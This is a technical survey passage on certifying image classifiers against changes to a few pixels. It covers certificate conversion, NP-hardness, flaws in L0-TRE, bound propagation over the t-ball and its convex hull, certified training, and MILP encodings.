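We can convert an L1 or L2 certificate into a guarantee against arbitrary changes to a certain number of pixels. Converting guarantees between distances is common. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that earlier work reached state-of-the-art L∞ guarantees by converting L2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing.

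If the pixels are grey and range from 0 to 1, each changed pixel moves by at most 1. Changing t pixels therefore gives

L1 distance ≤ t and L2 distance ≤ √t.

An L1 certificate with radius r covers changes to r pixels, and an L2 certificate covers changes to r² pixels, both rounded down. An L2 radius of 3, for example, covers nine pixels. In a colour image, one pixel can change in three channels, so changing t pixels can move the image by up to 3t in L1 distance and √(3t) in L2 distance. The certificates then cover r/3 and r²/3 pixels, again rounded down.

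An L∞ certificate needs a radius of 1 to cover a pixel's change from black to white. Smoothing gives particularly small L∞ radii, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes to theoretical limits, so better engineering is unlikely to raise them to 1.

The conversion from L1 looks the most promising because the L1 ball of radius t is convex and contains the whole t-ball. But it also contains impossible images, since its corners can lie far outside the valid range of pixel values, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen explain. For t = 5, it allows a single black pixel to become five times as bright as white. Unless the verifier also enforces the valid range, it has to prove that the network classifies these images correctly too.

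Current L2 certificates are much too small to cover arbitrary pixel changes. Hu and colleagues test their networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. With extra training images from a generative model, their best network has certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at these radii. These are strong results for the L2 norm, but changing one grey pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so none of the radii covers even one arbitrary grey pixel, let alone a colour one. A channel that starts near the middle of the range can't move as far, but even one at exactly 0.5 can move by 0.5, which is more than the largest radius.

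On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also test a radius of 1. Their largest network, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at this radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. A radius of 1 covers any change to one channel of one pixel. Covering all three channels would take a radius of √3 (about 1.73), unless every pixel in the photograph had a medium brightness.

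Levine and Feizi's median guarantee of 16 pixels on ImageNet would correspond to an L2 radius of √48, or about 6.9. The L2 certificates also cover slight changes to every pixel, so this radius does not make their classifier more robust in general.

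## How hard is the exact radius to compute, and what did the first method prove?

For a linear classifier, we can find the maximum safe radius exactly by sorting a list of numbers. For a neural network, no known method is both exact and fast on every case, and there is good reason to think that none exists. L0-TRE, by Ruan and colleagues, was the first tool to offer lower bounds on the radius. It searched the pixel sets one by one, and its bounds give a weaker guarantee than a proof would.

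### Sorting solves the linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The margin against a rival class is then also linear:

m(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each feature contributes its own term, whatever values the others have. Suppose every feature ranges from 0 to 1. If wᵢ is positive, an attacker does the most damage by setting feature i to 0, and if wᵢ is negative, by setting it to 1. The largest fall in the margin that feature i can cause is therefore

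sᵢ = wᵢxᵢ if wᵢ ≥ 0, and sᵢ = |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ) if wᵢ < 0.

The worst t features to change are those with the largest values of s, since swapping any of them for another feature cannot lower the margin further. The classifier withstands t changes exactly when these t values add up to less than m(x).

For example, take the weights 4, −5 and −2 with b = 4, and the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.5). The margin is 4 + 3.6 − 2 − 1 = 4.6. The three features can lower it by at most 3.6, 3 and 1, respectively. One change leaves a margin of at least 1.0, but two changes can bring it down to −2.0, so the maximum safe radius is 1. The second feature has the largest weight in magnitude, but the first can lower the margin more because its value can fall by 0.9, while the second's can rise by only 0.6.

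With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each rival class and take the smallest result. For MNIST, that means sorting nine lists of 784 numbers.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method is exact for binary features and runs in time proportional to the size of the classifier. It also gives a fast algorithm for decision diagrams, which *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses to compute maximum safe radii for binarised networks.

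### Why networks are harder

Sorting fails for a neural network because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. In the earlier example with the margin 1 − 2x₁x₂, ranking pixels individually would put both at the bottom, although changing both flips the prediction.

Given a classifier, a binary input and a number t, can changing at most t features alter the output? Barceló and colleagues call this problem "minimum change required" and prove that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with several layers. If the answer is yes, an adversarial example proves it and is quick to check. But a fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for all other problems whose solutions are quick to check, including many for which decades of research have found none. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

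The proof shows that a network can encode the vertex cover problem, a well-known hard problem that is NP-complete. An example is deciding whether t guards can be placed at the junctions of a museum's corridors so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end.

To turn the puzzle into a network, we need only two logical operations, and ReLUs can compute both. When a and b are 0 or 1,

a OR b = relu(1 − relu(1 − a − b)),

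and the AND of m such values is relu(their sum − (m − 1)). The network has one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there. It computes an OR for each corridor and then the AND of all the corridors, so it outputs 1 exactly when every corridor has a guard.

When every input value is 0, there are no guards, so the output is 0. Changing t values places t guards, and the output changes only if those guards cover every corridor. The maximum safe radius of the all-zero input is therefore one less than the smallest number of guards that can cover every corridor. If three junctions form a triangle, one guard always leaves the opposite corridor unwatched but two guards cover everything, so the radius is 1. The network is not much larger than the map of the museum, so a fast way to compute the radius would also solve the puzzle quickly.

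Barceló and colleagues prove this for binary inputs, but the same network works for grey pixels. If an attacker leaves both ends of some corridor at 0, the OR for that corridor is 0. The other m − 1 corridors contribute at most 1 each, so the AND is also 0, whatever brightness the attacker chooses elsewhere. Intermediate values therefore do not reduce the number of pixels the attacker has to change.

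No known kind of evidence for robustness is always as short as an adversarial example, so a proof may have to rule out an enormous number of cases.

### Hamming distance is not special in the worst case

The problem is hard even when we know which pixels the attacker can change. Barceló and colleagues also consider whether a network's output always stays the same when some features are fixed and the rest may change freely. Deciding this is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Verifying a single face of the t-ball is therefore already hard in the worst case.

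The same is true of L∞ robustness. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties described by linear constraints, such as L∞ robustness, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Worst-case hardness therefore cannot explain why there are many good verifiers for L∞ and few for Hamming distance.

The way running time grows with t may set Hamming distance apart. On binary inputs, we can always try flipping every set of up to t pixels. For t = 1 this takes 784 runs of an MNIST network, but each further pixel multiplies the work by a factor in the hundreds. Some NP-complete problems avoid this kind of growth. For instance, an algorithm for vertex cover can check whether t vertices are enough to cover a graph in time proportional to 2ᵗ times the size of the graph, so large graphs are manageable when t is small.

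Barceló and colleagues give evidence that networks in general allow no such shortcut. For networks whose weights have limited precision, they place the problem in a hierarchy of difficulty that treats t as a small, separate quantity. Once a network has six layers, the problem is at least as hard as any problem in the lowest level of this hierarchy, and deeper networks reach higher levels. The hierarchy is closely related to a better-known one that includes clique, the problem of finding t mutually connected points in a graph. Researchers widely believe that clique has no algorithm of the kind that works for vertex cover.

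All of these results concern the worst case. On the usual assumptions, they rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't rule out one that works for most of the networks we care about. A network that encodes a museum map is very different from one trained to read digits, and exact verifiers do finish on many trained networks.

### A count that is not a hardness proof

Ruan and colleagues also state that computing the maximum safe radius is NP-hard, but their argument does not prove it. They count how often one particular algorithm would have to run the network. Proving that a problem is NP-hard requires showing that a fast solution to it would also solve some other hard problem, as the museum construction does.

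The algorithm is a grid search. It picks a step size ε, tries 1/ε brightness values for each pixel, and does so for every combination of values in every set of pixels. There are n choose d sets of d pixels, and each gives (1/ε)ᵈ images. Adding these up for all d from 1 to n gives

(1 + 1/ε)ⁿ

images, apart from a difference of 1 for the unaltered image. This number grows exponentially with n, but it only shows that grid search is slow. The same count applies to a linear classifier. With ε = 0.25 and 784 pixels, grid search would take about 5⁷⁸⁴ evaluations to find a radius that we can get by sorting.

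Ruan and colleagues conclude that the problem is harder for Hamming distance than for the L1 and L2 norms, because grid search needs only (1/ε)ⁿ evaluations for those norms. This difference comes from how they count the options for each pixel. Under Hamming distance, a pixel can keep its original value or take one of the 1/ε grid values, which makes 1 + 1/ε options. For the other norms, they count only the grid values. If they included the original value there too, the number of evaluations would be the same.

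The reduction from vertex cover proves that the problem is NP-hard, but the comparison between norms has no support. The version Ruan and colleagues published in 2019 relies on the same proof.

### How L0-TRE works

Since an exact answer may take too long, Ruan and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the radius and narrow the gap between them. A user can stop at any time and keep the current bounds. The 2018 paper calls the tool L0-TRE, and the 2019 version calls it DeepTRE. Starting with t = 1, it does the following:

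1. It lists every set of t pixels. A 28 by 28 image has 784 sets for t = 1 and 306,936 for t = 2.
2. For each set, it tries a grid of brightness values and leaves the other pixels alone. With ε = 0.25 there are four values per pixel, so a pair of pixels gives 16 images.
3. For each set, it finds the image on which the original class gets its lowest score. It then ranks the sets by how far the score has fallen.
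4. It checks the label of the top-ranked image. If the label is unchanged, the tool raises the lower bound to t. If the label has changed, the radius is t − 1 and the search ends.
5. To get an upper bound, it applies the changes from the top-ranked set, then adds those from the next set, and so on until the label changes.
6. It looks for changes in the resulting image that it can undo without restoring the original label. The number of changed pixels that remain is the upper bound.

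The tool then increases t by one and starts again. If the label changes only after the tool has combined changes to ten pixels, several of those changes may have contributed nothing, and undoing them can bring the upper bound much closer to the true value.

Ruan and colleagues put all the grid images into one large array (a tensor) so that a graphics processor can handle them together. They describe this as a single query to the network, but it contains about 4.9 million images per MNIST digit at t = 2 and would contain 5.1 billion at t = 3. In their tests, running in parallel made the tool 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network. Moving from t = 2 to t = 3 multiplies the number of images by about 1,000, so the speed-up is too small to offset the work added by one more pixel.

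### What the tool reported

To reach t = 3, Ruan and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 14 by 14 pixels, so each image had 196 pixels and about 1.2 million sets of three. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers, which classified 98.73% of the test images correctly, and ran the tool on 5,300 images. Their robustness estimates averaged 1.97 after t = 1 and 2.1 at the end. At t = 1, the tool took less than a tenth of a second per image.

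In the hardest case shown, the first round found an upper bound of 27 pixels, 26 above the lower bound. The second round reduced the gap to 1. For most images, the bounds met after a few rounds.

The meaning of the 2.1 is not entirely clear. Ruan and colleagues describe global robustness as the average maximum safe radius, but their formula averages the smallest number of pixel changes that alters the label. Because the number of changed pixels is always whole, that smallest number is always one larger than the maximum safe radius. If the 2.1 follows the formula, the average maximum safe radius is 1.1.

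On full-size MNIST images, they ran the tool on 2,400 digits and stopped at t = 2. They also compared seven MNIST networks with different designs on 1,000 images, with the same limit. The deepest network had the highest test accuracy, 99.41%, but was less robust than the shallowest, which had the lowest accuracy, 97.75%. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, and that too many layers make a network less robust. The first conclusion needs only one counterexample, but the second is based on a single trained network of each design. No lower bound in this comparison can exceed 2, so larger differences between the networks must come from the upper bounds, which depend on how well the tool attacks each network.

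The ImageNet results are the easiest to misread. Ruan and colleagues tested five networks at t = 1 and compared them on one image. They report a local robustness of 2 for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16, which they call the most robust of the five. These estimates are midpoints between the lower and upper bounds. After t = 1 the lower bound is at most 1, so a midpoint of 15 means an upper bound of about 29. Even if we accept the tool's lower bound, the guarantee for VGG-16 covers one pixel, not 15. Going to t = 2 would have taken far more computation, because a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels.

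The upper bounds are more impressive. On CIFAR-10, the tool fooled a network by changing 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the five other methods compared, although it used only t = 1 and a coarse grid with ε = 0.5. On MNIST, it was 18 times faster than JSMA, an established attack for this distance. Running the network on an adversarial example confirms that the example fools it, so these results do not depend on any theorem.

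### What the grid can miss

L0-TRE tries only a few brightness values per pixel, so something has to rule out trouble between them. Ruan and colleagues appeal to a Lipschitz constant. Let K be this constant for the margin under the L∞ distance. If every allowed image lies within ε/2 of some grid image in each pixel, the margin is positive on all allowed images whenever

lowest margin on the grid > K · ε/2.

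This argument is sound for any t, but the tool never applies it. Step 4 checks whether a grid image keeps its label, not whether its margin exceeds K · ε/2, and Ruan and colleagues do not report K for any of their networks.

With the ε = 0.25 used in the MNIST experiments, the margin would have to exceed K/8. The scores are probabilities, so the margin is never more than 1, and no image could pass this test unless K was below 8. For a network with K = 100 and a margin of 1 everywhere on the grid, ε would have to be below 0.02. That would require more than 50 brightness values per pixel instead of four, and about 2,000 times as many images for each set of three pixels.

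The grid can give the wrong answer. Suppose the margin stays at 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, drops to −0.5 at 0.625, and is back at 1 from 0.75 onwards. A few ReLUs can produce this dip. If the grid consists of multiples of 0.25, every grid image has a margin of 1, so the tool finds no label change, even though setting the pixel to 0.625 changes the label.

For t = 1, we can avoid the problem by running the network on every image that differs from the original in one pixel. A grey pixel in an ordinary image file has 256 possible values, so an MNIST digit has only 784 × 255 = 199,920 such variants. Checking them all gives a proof for stored images without any Lipschitz constant. For t = 2, there are about 20 billion variants per digit, so this method is of little use beyond t = 1.

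### The largest fall is not always the worst case

The lower bound has another flaw, which would remain even if the grid were infinitely fine. The tool ranks images by how far the original class's score has fallen, then checks the label of only the top-ranked image. Ruan and colleagues argue that this is enough because, if some image with at most t changed pixels had a different label, the top-ranked image would have lost at least as much confidence, so its label would have changed too.

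The last step does not follow when there are more than two classes. A prediction changes when a rival's score overtakes that of the original class, and this depends on the rival as well. Suppose the original image has scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes, and consider two altered versions:

- The first has scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The original class has lost 0.50 but still wins.
- The second has scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The original class has lost only 0.45, but the second class has overtaken it.

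The tool ranks the first image higher, checks that its label is unchanged, and raises the lower bound to t. The second image is an adversarial example with at most t changed pixels, so the new lower bound is false.

The argument does work for two classes, because the label changes exactly when the original class's score falls below 0.5. With more classes, it still works if the original class scores above 0.5 on the top-ranked image, since no other class can score higher. Many of the reported lower bounds may have met this condition, but Ruan and colleagues do not report the scores, and with ten classes an image can keep its label with a score barely above 0.1.

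Fixing this would take almost no extra computation, because the tool has already run the network on every grid image. It could check all the labels instead of one. It could also rank the images by margin. But the 2019 version keeps the original rule, and Ruan and colleagues refer readers to the 2018 appendix for the proofs.

Their proof that the upper bounds never get worse as t increases contains a similar slip. They assume that if one set of changes lowers the original class's score more than another, it also leads to an adversarial example with fewer changed pixels. This is harmless in practice because the tool can always keep the smallest adversarial example it has found so far.

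Even with both flaws in the lower bound fixed, the method could establish only very small radii. To show that no change to eight pixels of an MNIST digit alters the classification, it would have to search about 3 × 10¹⁸ sets of pixels, so later exact verifiers examine many sets at once.

### An average is not a worst case

Ruan and colleagues write that global robustness aims to capture the worst case among a set of inputs, but they compute an average over test images, which can be much higher than the worst case. If nine images have a maximum safe radius of 0 and a tenth has a radius of 21, the average is 2.1, although an attacker could change the label of nine of the ten images by changing a single pixel in each. The distribution of radii, or the share of images that withstand t changes, would be more informative.

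Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen classify this approach as sampling. They measured how much a sample can miss for other kinds of change, such as shifts in brightness. On average, their verifier showed that the confidence threshold δ was at least 9.2 times as high as a search of the dataset suggested. Part of the difference may come from meaningless noise inputs, which their definition includes but a test set does not. If a network will only receive images like those in the test set, the average radius is a reasonable estimate of its typical robustness, provided the individual radii are correct.

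## Can bound propagation handle a ball that is not convex?

Linear bound propagation encloses a network's output between two linear functions of the input. To finish a proof, the verifier needs only the minimum of a linear function over the neighbourhood. For a t-ball, it can find this minimum exactly by sorting, so the ball's shape causes no error in that step. But the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful. On several networks, bound propagation alone could not certify any image against a change to one pixel.

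### From the margin back to the input

A ReLU network alternates between ReLUs and linear layers, which compute weighted sums. Without the ReLUs, the margin would be a linear function of the pixels, and we could find the maximum safe radius by sorting, as for any linear classifier. A verifier therefore replaces each ReLU with two straight lines that bound it from below and above.

Let v be the value that enters a ReLU, and suppose v stays between l and u for every input in the neighbourhood. If l is at least 0, the ReLU simply outputs v, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0, so in both cases it is already linear on this range. Otherwise the kink lies inside the range, and the verifier uses

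αv ≤ relu(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's outputs at the two ends of the range. For the lower line, verifiers commonly set α to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small.

The upper line is least accurate at v = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. The line gives 0.5 there if the range runs from −1 to 1, and 5 if it runs from −10 to 10. A range ten times as wide makes the error ten times as large.

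The verifier starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLU outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then does the same for the layer before, and continues until only the input features remain. The result is a linear function

g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

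that satisfies g(z) ≤ m(z) for every z in the neighbourhood. If the lowest value of g there is positive, so is the lowest margin.

The ranges l and u come from the same procedure. The verifier treats each hidden unit as if it were the output, finds linear functions below and above it, and takes the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one over the neighbourhood. It works layer by layer from the input, because the linear functions for one layer affect the ranges in the next. The neighbourhood matters only when the verifier minimises or maximises a linear function, so we can adapt a box verifier to Hamming distance by replacing only that step. Deng and colleagues prove that the rest of the procedure stays sound after this change.

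### The t most harmful features

The sorting method for linear classifiers also works for g. If feature i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ, the most it can lower g is

sᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) if wᵢ ≥ 0, and sᵢ = |wᵢ|(bᵢ − xᵢ) if wᵢ < 0.

It follows that

lowest value of g on Bₜ(x) = g(x) − (the sum of the t largest sᵢ).

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this the top-t bound. We find the highest value in the same way, using the features that can raise g the most. In a colour image, we first add up the contributions of each pixel's three channels and then choose t pixels. A box verifier subtracts all n contributions instead of only t.

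A linear function has the same minimum over the ball as over the ball's convex hull. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the ball, and the function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The bound computed in this step is therefore no looser because the ball is not convex.

But non-convexity still limits what the method can prove. Every minimum and maximum is the same over the hull as over the ball, so a successful proof covers the whole hull. The proof therefore fails if the hull contains a misclassified image outside the ball, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the earlier example. Covering the hull also makes a successful proof stronger. If all the pixels of an MNIST image are black or white, a proof for t = 4 also covers any valid change of 1/255 to all 784 pixels, which a Hamming-distance guarantee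 alone does not.

### The shape of the hull

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an exact description of the hull. Let δᵢ(z) be the distance feature i has moved from its original value, as a share of the distance to the end of its range in that direction. If a feature that ranges from −1 to 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3, it has moved 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, so δᵢ is about 0.235. If the feature hasn't moved, δᵢ is 0, and if it has reached the end of its range, δᵢ is 1. The theorem states that

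convex hull of Bₜ(x) = { z in D : δ₁(z) + … + δₙ(z) ≤ t }.

Without the requirement that z lie in D, the inequality describes a polytope P that resembles an L1 ball but is stretched by different amounts in different directions, depending on how far each feature is from the two ends of its range. The hull is the intersection of P and D, and D is the smallest box that contains the ball. For a colour image, δᵢ is the largest share among the pixel's channels.

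In the example of a black image with three pixels, δᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. For t = 2, the hull consists of all images whose total brightness is at most 2. This is the cube with the corner at (1, 1, 1) cut off.

The ball lies inside both D and P, and both are convex, so the hull lies inside their intersection. We must also show that the intersection lies inside the hull. The intersection is closed, bounded and convex, so it is the hull of its extreme points, which are the points that do not lie midway between two others in the set. It is therefore enough to show that every extreme point of the intersection has at most t changed features.

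Suppose a point in the intersection has two features that are only partway to the end of their range. We can increase one δ slightly and reduce the other by the same amount, or do the reverse. Both results stay in the set, and the original point lies midway between them, so it is not extreme. If exactly one feature is partway, the sum of the δᵢ is not a whole number, so it is below t. We can then move that feature slightly in either direction, so this point is not extreme either. Every δᵢ at an extreme point is therefore 0 or 1, and since they add up to at most t, at most t features have changed.

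The volumes of these sets have exact formulas too. The polytope's volume is tⁿ/n! times that of the box, and

vol(hull) = vol(P) · Σ (−1)ʳ (n choose r) (1 − r/t)ⁿ, summed over r from 0 to t − 1.

The hull's share of the box equals the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at most t. For three pixels and t = 2, this share is 5/6, and P is larger than the box. As the number of features grows, the hull and P quickly become almost equal in volume. For 20 features and t = 2, P is only 0.002% larger than the hull, while the box is about two trillion times as large as the hull.

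A verifier that uses P and ignores the box gets much worse bounds, even though the corners of P contain almost no volume. A linear function over a polytope always reaches its lowest value at a corner, and the corners of P extend far outside the valid range. At such a corner, a single feature has moved t times as far as it can within that range, so the lowest value over P is g(x) minus t times the largest sᵢ.

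Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three bounds on three MNIST networks, using one image per network. For each size up to 200, they drew 500 random sets of pixels and allowed only the pixels in that set to change. The top-t bound succeeded at least as often as the box bound, and for t > 1 it did much better than the bound over P. For t > 4, even the box bound did better than the bound over P, although the box has a vastly larger volume than P.

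### A worked example

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the difference with a network small enough to check by hand. It has three input features, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = 2z₁ − 3z₂ + 7z₃

h₂ = −4z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃

output = 8 + 2 relu(h₁) − relu(h₂).

The original input is x = (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and we want to prove that the output stays at or above 0 when up to two features change.

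At x, h₁ is 3.95 and h₂ is 3.15. The three features can lower h₁ by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Subtracting all three gives the box's lower bound on h₁, −12. Subtracting the two largest gives the top-t bound, −10.6, and subtracting the largest twice gives the bound over P, −19.15. Similarly, the features can raise h₂ by at most 2.8, 2 and 1.05, so the upper bounds on h₂ are 9 for the box, 7.95 for the t-ball and 8.75 for P.

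| Neighbourhood | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 to 12 | −9 to 9 | −1 to 32 |
| L1-like polytope P | −19.15 to 9.95 | −7.25 to 8.75 | −0.75 to 34.60 |
| t-ball, t = 2 | −10.6 to 9.55 | −7 to 7.95 | 0.05 to 31.15 |

Both hidden units can be negative or positive, so both ReLUs need lines. In the formula for the output, relu(h₁) has a positive weight, so we need its lower line. The range of h₁ extends at least as far below zero as above it in all three cases, which makes α = 0, and the lower line is simply 0. Since relu(h₂) has a negative weight, we need its upper line. For the t-ball, this gives

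output ≥ 8 − 7.95(h₂ + 7)/14.95.

The right-hand side is lowest when h₂ is highest. At h₂ = 7.95 it equals 8 − 7.95 = 0.05, which proves that the output is always positive. The same steps give 8 − 9 = −1 for the box and 8 − 8.75 = −0.75 for P, so the proof fails for both.

The bound of 0.05 is the true minimum. At (−1, 1, 0.65), which differs from x in two features, h₁ is −0.45 and h₂ is 7.95, so the output is exactly 0.05. The property is false on the two larger sets, so a better treatment of the ReLUs would not have helped. The box contains (−1, 1, 0.7), where all three features have changed and the output is −0.1. The polytope contains (−1.19, 0.72, 0.65), where the output is −0.13, but this is not a valid input because its first value is below −1.

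### Where the bound fails

Real networks have thousands of ReLUs, and the errors from their lines add up. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built the top-t bound into GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that runs on graphics processors. They tested it on eight networks, using the first 100 test images for each and allowing any single pixel to change (t = 1). Calzone, a complete verifier, had already determined how many of these images were robust. One of the datasets, Fashion-MNIST, contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The neuron counts come from Deng and colleagues, who tested the same networks.

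| Network | Neurons | Robust at t = 1 | Proved by the bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, standard version | 3,604 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 3,604 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 4,504 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 75 | 0 |
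| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 4,504 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 61 | 0 |

The minimum over the ball is exact, so the loss of precision must come from the lines used to bound each ReLU. Any pixel may take any value, which gives many hidden units a wide range. The verifier must allow for an error at each of these units, even though a change to one pixel may affect only a few of them.

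For example, suppose an image has 100 grey pixels, all at 0.5, and the margin is

5 − relu(x₁ − 0.5) − … − relu(x₁₀₀ − 0.5).

Changing one pixel lowers the margin to 4.5 at worst. But any of the 100 pixels could be the one that changes, so the input to every ReLU ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At the original image, each upper line gives 0.25 where the ReLU outputs 0. These errors add up to 25, and the top-t bound for t = 1 is −20.25.

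If we instead check 100 cases, each with one known pixel free to vary, 99 of the ReLUs in each case have a fixed input and need no lines. The bound is exactly 4.5. This is why the top-t bound is much more useful to complete verifiers when they apply it to smaller sets of pixels.

Small L∞ balls avoid the problem. If every pixel in this image may change by up to 0.01, the values entering the ReLUs range only from −0.01 to 0.01, and the lower bound on the margin is 4, which is the true minimum. The proof is easier than when a single pixel can change completely, even though all 100 pixels can change at once.

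The width of the ranges also depends on the first layer. In a convolutional network, a first-layer unit may take input from only a 3 by 3 block of pixels. If its nine weights all have size w, an L∞ change of 0.01 can shift its value by up to 0.09w, while turning one black pixel white shifts it by w. In a fully connected network, the unit takes input from all 784 pixels, so with weights of the same size, the L∞ change can shift its value by up to 7.84w, while the single-pixel change still shifts it by only w. This may partly explain why the fully connected network did so well, although it is also the smallest of the eight.

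Network size matters because errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next. But size does not explain everything. The small convolutional network trained on attacks had 57 proofs on MNIST, while a network of the same size had none on Fashion-MNIST.

α-CROWN chooses the slopes α by optimisation instead of using a fixed rule. Deng and colleagues note that it tightens the bounds but still treats the whole ball as a single problem. It would make no difference in the example with 100 pixels, because the error there comes from the upper lines, which depend only on l and u.

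### Earlier versions of the bound

The idea of adding up the largest contributions is older than the hull theorem. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, used it with interval bound propagation, a simpler method that passes only a lower and an upper limit from each layer to the next. If an attacker may change k pixels, the limits for a first-layer unit are

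its original value ± the sum of its k largest weights in absolute value.

This bound is sound for pixels between 0 and 1, but it allows each pixel to move by a full 1 in either direction. A pixel that starts at 0.9 and has a weight of 4 can raise the unit's value by only 0.4, but the formula allows 4. The formula also counts each colour channel as a separate value, so on CIFAR-10 a result for k = 10 covers changes to only three whole pixels.

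In the same year, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that automates linear bound propagation for many network designs. The user specifies the neighbourhood, and the library minimises the final linear function over it. For an L∞ ball of radius ε, the library subtracts ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an L1 ball, only the largest weight matters. The paper also handles a limited number of replaced words in a text. Deng and colleagues credit the library with a top-t formula for Hamming distance, which likewise counts channels, not pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the bound to features with any range and to pixels with several channels.

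### Training against the bound

If the bound is too loose for ordinary networks, we can train a network for which it is tight, which is called certified training. Chiang and colleagues compute a lower bound on the margin against each rival class and train the network to raise these bounds instead of the margins on the unaltered image. They start by allowing no change to the image and gradually allow more, because training is otherwise unstable.

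The table below shows results for their fully connected networks, with a separate network for each k. The last column gives the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation, using the classifiers with the largest median radius. On CIFAR-10, those classifiers label 78.3% of unaltered images correctly.

| Data | k | Accuracy after certified training | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy with ablation |
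|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | 4 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 48.4% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 42.2% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.0% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

The MNIST results are strong for such a simple bound. The network is guaranteed to withstand changes to any ten pixels on 86.8% of the test images, so its median certified radius is at least 10, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's classifier. The guarantee also holds with certainty and applies to an ordinary network that runs once per image.

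On CIFAR-10, certified training does worse than ablation at every k, even though its formula counts channels. Accuracy on unaltered images also falls, from about 66% for ordinary networks in the same paper to 37% for k = 10. Certified training also lowers accuracy for other distances. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, their best network labelled 46.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 33.4%.

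Convolutional networks usually do better on images, but they did worse here. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first layer's filters from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11 to get tighter ranges. A 3 by 3 filter on a grey image covers only nine pixels, so if ten may change, the range is as wide as if every pixel could. Even with the larger filters, switching from a fully connected to a convolutional network lowered certified accuracy from 90.8% to 75.9% on MNIST and from 25.6% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10.

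More recent results suggest that this kind of training can make a network easier to verify without making it noticeably harder to attack. Deng and colleagues used auto_LiRPA to retrain the fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons against Hamming-distance changes, then ran their complete verifier on both versions. At t = 5, retraining raised the number of images proved robust from 47 to 61 out of 100, but their attacks still succeeded on 30 images, down from 31. At t = 6, the attacks succeeded on 40 images both before and after retraining. At t = 3, the verifier proved every image that the attacks had failed on, and retraining cut the average time per proof from 4.7 seconds to 0.9.

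## How can a verifier cover every possible set of changed pixels?

A complete verifier has to rule out trillions of sets of changed pixels without examining them one at a time. The most direct way is to give the whole problem, including the choice of pixels, to an optimisation solver. This works on some small networks, but verifiers do better by proving robustness for larger groups of pixels, each of which contains many of these sets. On small MNIST networks, the latest of these verifiers can usually prove robustness to five changed pixels within half an hour, and sometimes to six.

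### One variable per pixel

A MILP solver minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and some of its variables may take only whole values. To describe the t-ball of an image x, we give each pixel i a variable aᵢ that is either 0 or 1 and require

xᵢ − aᵢxᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ xᵢ + aᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ t,

where z is the altered image and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If aᵢ is 0, both limits equal xᵢ, so the pixel cannot change. If aᵢ is 1, the limits are 0 and 1, so the pixel can take any value. The three channels of a colour pixel share one variable, which makes the cap apply to pixels and not to channels.

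The solver also needs the network. Its weighted sums are already linear, but each ReLU whose input v can be negative or positive needs another variable d that is 0 or 1. If v lies between l and u, the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ ud and h ≤ v − l(1 − d).

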